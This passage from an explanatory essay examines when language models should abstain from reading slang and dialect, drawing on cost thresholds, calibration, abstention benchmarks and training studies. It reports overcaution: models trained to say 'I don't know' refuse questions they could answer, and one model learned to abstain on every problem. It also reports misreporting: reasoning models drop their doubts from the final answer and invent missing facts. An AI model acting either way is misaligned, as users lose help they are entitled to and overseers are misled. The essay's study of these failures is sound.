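The school also has to worry about dismissing a real threat. Suppose the penalty for this is 100, and let *p* now be the probability that the post is a threat. The model should call the post a threat only if (1 − *p*) × 20 < 1, so *p* must be above 0.95. It should call the post harmless only if *p* × 100 < 1, so *p* must be below 0.01. In between, it should pass the post to a person. A model that is 97% sure the post is harmless should therefore still pass it on.

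The rule works only if *p* is the real chance of being right. If a model assigns 0.96 to an accusation but is right 80% of the time at that confidence, it will answer under the rule and incur an average penalty of 4, instead of 1 for abstaining. An underconfident model that assigns 0.45 to its explanations of slang but is right 75% of the time will abstain and incur a penalty of 1, when answering would average 0.5. Dialect can cause overconfidence. In *DIA-HARM*, most of the false alarms that dialect caused in trained detectors had confidence high enough to pass even the accusation threshold.

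### Five ways to respond

A model below the threshold has several ways to hold back, and the best one depends on what it lacks.

| What the model lacks | Example | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important | "She ate", under a singer's video | Answer |
| The meaning of an expression | "Marcus went full dremmock" | Name the expression and ask what it means, or pass the passage to someone who uses it |
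| A fact that the user may know | The gym post, sent in by the writer's teacher | Ask whether anything is happening in the gym on Friday |
| A fact that the user can't supply | The gym post, in an automatic moderation queue | Pass it to a person who can find out |
| A single intended meaning | A politician's deniable phrase | Give several readings and say who would take which |
| Any way to settle the question from the text | Whether a rapper's violent line is true | Refuse to answer that question, but explain the slang |

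Wen and colleagues propose three separate checks for deciding when a model should abstain: whether anyone could answer the question, how confident the model is in its answer, and whether answering would conflict with values such as safety, privacy or fairness. A single confidence score isn't enough, because the third check can justify a refusal even when the model is sure. For example, if a stranger asks whether the person who wrote a post is gay, the model should decline however many clues the post contains.

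### Grading the responses

A tester can grade these responses using two versions of the gym post. In one, a school official gives the model only the post, and the best response is to ask for the missing fact. In the other, the official adds that the writer's dance crew is competing in the gym on Friday, and the model should say that the post is a boast. The table gives invented penalties, with 0 for the best response.

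| Response | Post alone | Contest mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| "This is a threat of arson." | 20 | 20 |
| "This is a boast about a dance contest." | 10 | 0 |
| "It could be a threat, or a boast about an event in the gym." | 1 | 3 |
| "Is anything happening in the gym on Friday?" | 0 | 2 |
| "I can't tell. Someone who knows the writer should look at this today." | 1 | 3 |
| "I can't help with that." | 4 | 4 |

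When the model sees only the post, its confident answer of "boast" is correct but unsupported, and the same model would probably give that answer about a real plan. The flat refusal does worse than the other cautious responses because it gives the official nothing to act on.

Across the two versions, a model that always refuses gets 8 points, one that always passes the post on gets 4, and one that always asks gets 2. Only a model that asks in the first version and answers in the second gets none. As in the withheld-fact test, a full test would add a version in which the facts point to arson.

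### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One question gives the dose of a drug per kilogram for a dog and asks how much to give her, without stating her weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or concern something nobody knows. The researchers counted a response as abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed real doubt, asked for clarification or pointed out the problem.

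Models nearly always abstained on one set of questions about unknowable things, but almost never on medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the details about the patient. The medical questions are more like a passage without its context. Model size made almost no difference. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 abstained about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and in some cases the model made up the missing fact. Two pairs of models are a small sample, and all the models in the study are now old (the best known are GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Another language model decided which responses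 counted as abstention, and it agreed with human judgement 88% of the time.

All 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* are in English, and none focuses on dialect or slang. The nearest are a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns and a set of questions about stereotyped groups that leave out who did what. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model would abstain on the gym post, but its method would suit slang well. For some of the mathematics and science questions, the researchers deleted the background and kept both versions, much as the withheld-fact test does. They also found that a prompt describing when to abstain made models abstain more often without many needless refusals, so a tester should report results with and without such a prompt.

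### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied why a model would express doubt in its reasoning and then answer. They gave five reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters flawed mathematics problems, for example with a necessary condition missing, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. R1-Distill-Llama-8B did so for 17% of the problems, and Qwen3-14B, the best of the five, for 54%. In some failures the model invented the missing information, and in others it repeated the same reasoning until it reached the length limit.

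When the researchers interrupted the circling attempts and demanded an answer, the models could correctly say "I don't know" in more than half of them. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems by the model's internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. Monitoring this signal and steering the model towards abstaining raised the abstention rate from 17% to 61% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 54% to 78% for Qwen3-14B. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by only 1 to 2 points.

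Such a system depends on the model producing a signal that something is missing. A model that has learned only the literal sense of "burning down" may produce no such signal for the gym post.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures detection and abstention separately. After ordinary training on questions with missing information, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model detected the problem in 77.8% of them but abstained in only 63.6%. Gu and colleagues then trained models to write a verdict of "answerable" or "unanswerable" before attempting a solution, and to stop if the verdict was "unanswerable". These models abstained in nearly all the cases where they detected the problem. For slang, a model could first check whether it can interpret every expression in the passage and whether a different speaker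 would change the reading.

Part of their training reward resembles the grid for the gym post but ranks the errors differently. A correct answer or a justified abstention earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and a needless abstention loses 1. This discourages a model from giving up on mathematics problems. In a system that accuses people of making threats, it would penalize the model more for abstaining on a harmless post than for calling it a threat.

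In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop reasoning once they had noticed missing information. They found that models typically noticed it within the first quarter of their reasoning and then carried on. The reward was:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (share of the reasoning that comes after the model first mentions missing information)

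A model that mentions the gap in the fifth of 20 sentences but abstains only at the end scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.625, whereas it would score 1 if it stopped at the fifth sentence and abstained.

Across three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, correct abstention rose by about 15 to 18 points (the paper gives two averages), reasoning became 44% shorter, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 3 points. But rewarding accuracy alone also improved abstention, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 2 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from practice on unanswerable questions, which made up about 60% of the training set, and the penalty may mainly save time.

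Tsvilodub and colleagues also gave some of the questions to people, who judged which ones were answerable more reliably than the untrained reasoning models did. People often erred by making assumptions. For example, a person asked who the prime minister is may name the one in their own country, while a model is more likely to err by estimating a missing number. An outsider reading slang may err as people did here, by filling in what they don't know from the habits of their own community.

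### Leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) covers much newer models, but only on factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. A model therefore gains by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, the same threshold as for the casual explanation of slang. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

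The published scores imply very different habits of answering and abstaining. The last two columns score the same answers using the penalties for the slang explanation and the accusation.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Average cost, *E* = 2 | Average cost, *E* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 0.54 | 4.5 |

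Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, and the two models perform similarly when the penalty for errors is low. When the penalty is high, Claude Fable 5.1's guesses incur more than three times the other model's penalty. A platform that chose a model by accuracy alone would pick the one less suited to making accusations.

Models still rarely ask for missing facts. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some of their requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, and 53% concerned something the user had already said.

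The answers could also mislead the agent. In one typical failure, the agent asked which year the user meant, and the simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024. An answer about slang can mislead a model in the same way if the person answering is guessing.

Coding assistants differ widely in how often they ask the user questions. *SWE-Journey* (2026) reports that most models asked one on fewer than 20% of turns. Claude Opus 5 asked on more than half, and its questions helped it work out what the user wanted. A tester should therefore record both whether a model asks a question and what the question is about.

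### Training a model to abstain

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to replace its wrong answers with "I don't know" and train it on the result. Several studies reviewed by Wen and colleagues found that this can make a model refuse questions it could have answered. Training the model on pairs of responses, so that it learns to prefer answering when it knows and declining when it doesn't, reduces the problem. The survey also cites evidence that training a model on facts that are new to it makes it more likely to invent others. A developer who trains a model on a new slang glossary should therefore check afterwards whether it has started to make up meanings.

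A model trained to ask questions can also ask too many. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026), a model trained this way often asked unnecessary questions when the request was explicit.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the outcomes of its own attempts, can directly teach it the rule for when to abstain. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and *c* for abstaining. If the probability of success is *p*, answering earns *p* on average, so the model should answer only when *p* is greater than *c*. The threshold is therefore *c*, which would be 0.5 for the slang explanation and 0.95 for the accusation.

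Ordinary training with this reward often failed. Suppose a model early in training solves 20% of its problems and *c* is 0.4. Abstaining earns more than trying, so the model learns to abstain. Soon it rarely tries, so it has almost no successes to learn from. In one experiment, a small model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

Arora and colleagues avoided this by having training maximise a different quantity:

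(1 − *c*) × log(probability of success) + *c* × log(probability of no error)

The logarithm of the probability of success falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training always pushes a model that never attempts an answer to start doing so. With *c* = 0.4, the same small model solved 21% of the problems and abstained on 58% at the end of training.

A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, learned five levels of caution, which the user could choose in the prompt. On problems from a hard mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. But these figures imply that at most two-thirds of its answers were right, although at this setting (*c* = 0.8) it should have answered only when its chance of being right was above 80%. The competition problems were probably harder than its training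 problems. A model that learned caution on familiar slang might be similarly overconfident on new slang.

The caution partly carried over to other subjects. On *AbstentionBench*, the model's F1 for abstention rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary chat model from the same family scored 0.590.

A developer who can't retrain a model can put the scoring rule in the prompt. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told models that a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, which implies a confidence threshold of 0.7 for answering. The prompt also asked for a confidence score and listed principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence.

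To see whether a model abstained on the right questions, the researchers asked for its best guess each time it declined. When they simply told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29% of the questions and held back 53% of the answers it would have got right. With the full prompt (payoffs, confidence score and principles), it answered 56% and held back 19%. But only about 65% of the answers it gave were right, so it too was answering below its threshold. A plain cutoff on stated confidence did slightly better for this model, though the full prompt was better on average across three models.

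Asking for a best guess would work equally well for slang. If a model says it doesn't know "prepone" but then correctly guesses that it means moving a meeting earlier, it was too cautious.

### Feedback in related languages

These methods may not work as well outside standard English. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested existing abstention methods on machine-translated questions, scoring each by how often the model abstained when its answer was wrong and answered when it was right. In languages with little training text, such as Bengali and Tamil, performance was up to 20.5% worse than in languages with plenty. One cause was that a model whose stated confidence varied sensibly in well-resourced languages gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question in the others.

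Feng and colleagues had the model answer a question, comment on its answer in three related languages, and then abstain if it judged the answer false. This improved performance in the less-resourced languages by up to 9.2% over the other methods. With GPT-4 on exam questions, the score in these languages was 0.678 with comments in related languages, 0.631 with comments in random languages and 0.617 with comments in English. GPT-4 scored higher in the well-resourced languages, at 0.785.

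Feng and colleagues found that comments were most useful when they contradicted one another. They did not test dialects, but a tester could adapt the method by asking a model to explain a passage as readers from several communities might understand it, and having it abstain when the explanations disagree. The comments all come from one model, however, so if its training data never used "burn down" as praise, none of them will include that meaning.

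### A guarantee that slang can break

If insiders label enough of the readings above a threshold, a tester can check with 90% confidence that at most 5% of all readings above it are wrong. This assumes that future posts resemble the labelled ones.

Slang breaks this assumption when a word changes its meaning, because the model keeps giving the old reading with the same confidence. Suppose the model misreads 4% of the posts on which its confidence is above a threshold. A word that appears in a tenth of these posts then changes from praise to an insult, and the model now misreads half of the posts that contain it. The error rate above the same threshold rises to 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50%, or 8.6%, and the model's confidence doesn't reveal the change.

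Only fresh labels will reveal a rise in the error rate, and a few won't be enough. If the platform has insiders check 100 new readings and raises an alarm when nine or more are wrong, the alarm would almost never sound at the old error rate of 4%, but it would sound only about half the time at 8.6%. Labelling extra posts that contain words whose use has suddenly increased is more efficient, as is suspending automatic decisions on posts with expressions that were absent from the labelled sample. Suspending those decisions won't catch familiar words with new meanings, so the platform also needs insiders who can report them.

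### Who should review the doubtful cases

The cost rule assumed that abstaining costs *A* and the matter ends there. In moderation, a person then has to interpret the post, and that person can be wrong too. If the reviewer has a probability *h* of being right, passing the post on costs *A* + (1 − *h*) × *E*. This is cheaper than letting the model answer only when:

*h* > *p* + *A*/*E*

Given the costs of the accusation, the reviewer must be right at least 5 percentage points more often than the model to justify the review. If the model is 70% sure of its reading, a reviewer who is right 95% of the time reduces the average cost from 6 to 2, but one who is right 65% of the time raises it to 8.

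Outsiders may well fall into the second group. Professional moderators did worse than Claude at understanding the context of Gen Alpha slang, and online workers did worse than Gemini at spotting dog whistles. *h* should be the reviewer's accuracy on the posts the model passes on, which are often the ones that confuse outsiders. A platform should measure it by mixing posts with known answers into each reviewer's queue.

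When the model can't interpret a post, the reviewer should be someone who has the knowledge it lacks. A post with an unknown expression should go to a person who uses that expression. If the missing fact is about the situation, a teacher who can speak to the pupil, or a moderator who can open the whole thread, may be more useful than an expert on slang. In the Tennessee case, someone who had read the friends' earlier teasing could have recognised the girl's message as an offensive joke. Insiders can explain how each audience would take a deliberately ambiguous phrase, but the platform still has to decide whether such phrases break its rules.

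The model should send its reason along with the post, such as "I don't know 'dremmock'" or "this depends on whether there is a contest". The platform can't tell whom to ask from a score of 0.6 alone. Reviewers should write down their own reading before they see the model's, since a fluent explanation could persuade them. Like annotators, they need to be able to answer "I can't tell".

### Is abstention worse service?

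A model that is less confident in interpreting a dialect will abstain on it more often. Speakers of that dialect will then wait longer for decisions, explain themselves more often and have more of their messages read by strangers. The objection is that this is discrimination, even if every abstention follows the cost rule. Someone who has to explain ordinary words to a model every day gets worse service than someone who simply gets an answer.

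The usual reply is that confident mistakes would be worse, and a worked example supports this only under a certain condition. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.99 on 80% of standard English posts and 40% of dialect posts, and 0.7 on the rest. The table gives the average penalty per post, using the penalties for the accusation.

| What happens to the posts at 0.7 | Standard English | Dialect | Gap |
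|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers them | 1.36 | 3.68 | 2.32 |
| Reviewers who are always right read them | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Reviewers read them, but misread one dialect post in five | 0.36 | 3.08 | 2.72 |

With good reviewers, abstention helps dialect speakers most, even though the model refers three times as many of their posts to reviewers. With reviewers who often misread the dialect, abstention still reduces the loss to dialect speakers by 0.60 per post, but it reduces the loss to speakers of standard English by 1.00, so the gap between the groups is wider than it was without abstention. Abstention can therefore be defended against the charge of unequal service only if the reviewers understand the dialect.

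Even then, abstention doesn't fix the model's weakness, and it can make that weakness easier to ignore, because a post waiting in a queue attracts less attention than a false accusation. Feng and colleagues measured how evenly each method of abstaining served speakers of different languages. Using comments in related languages reduced the inequality by 12.9% compared with the next most even method. A platform could do something similar for dialects by publishing how often it defers each group's posts, how long the writers wait and how often the reviewers are right. The deferred posts also show which expressions the model doesn't know. If the writers agree, developers can use insiders' explanations to teach the model those expressions, which should reduce the number of deferred posts.
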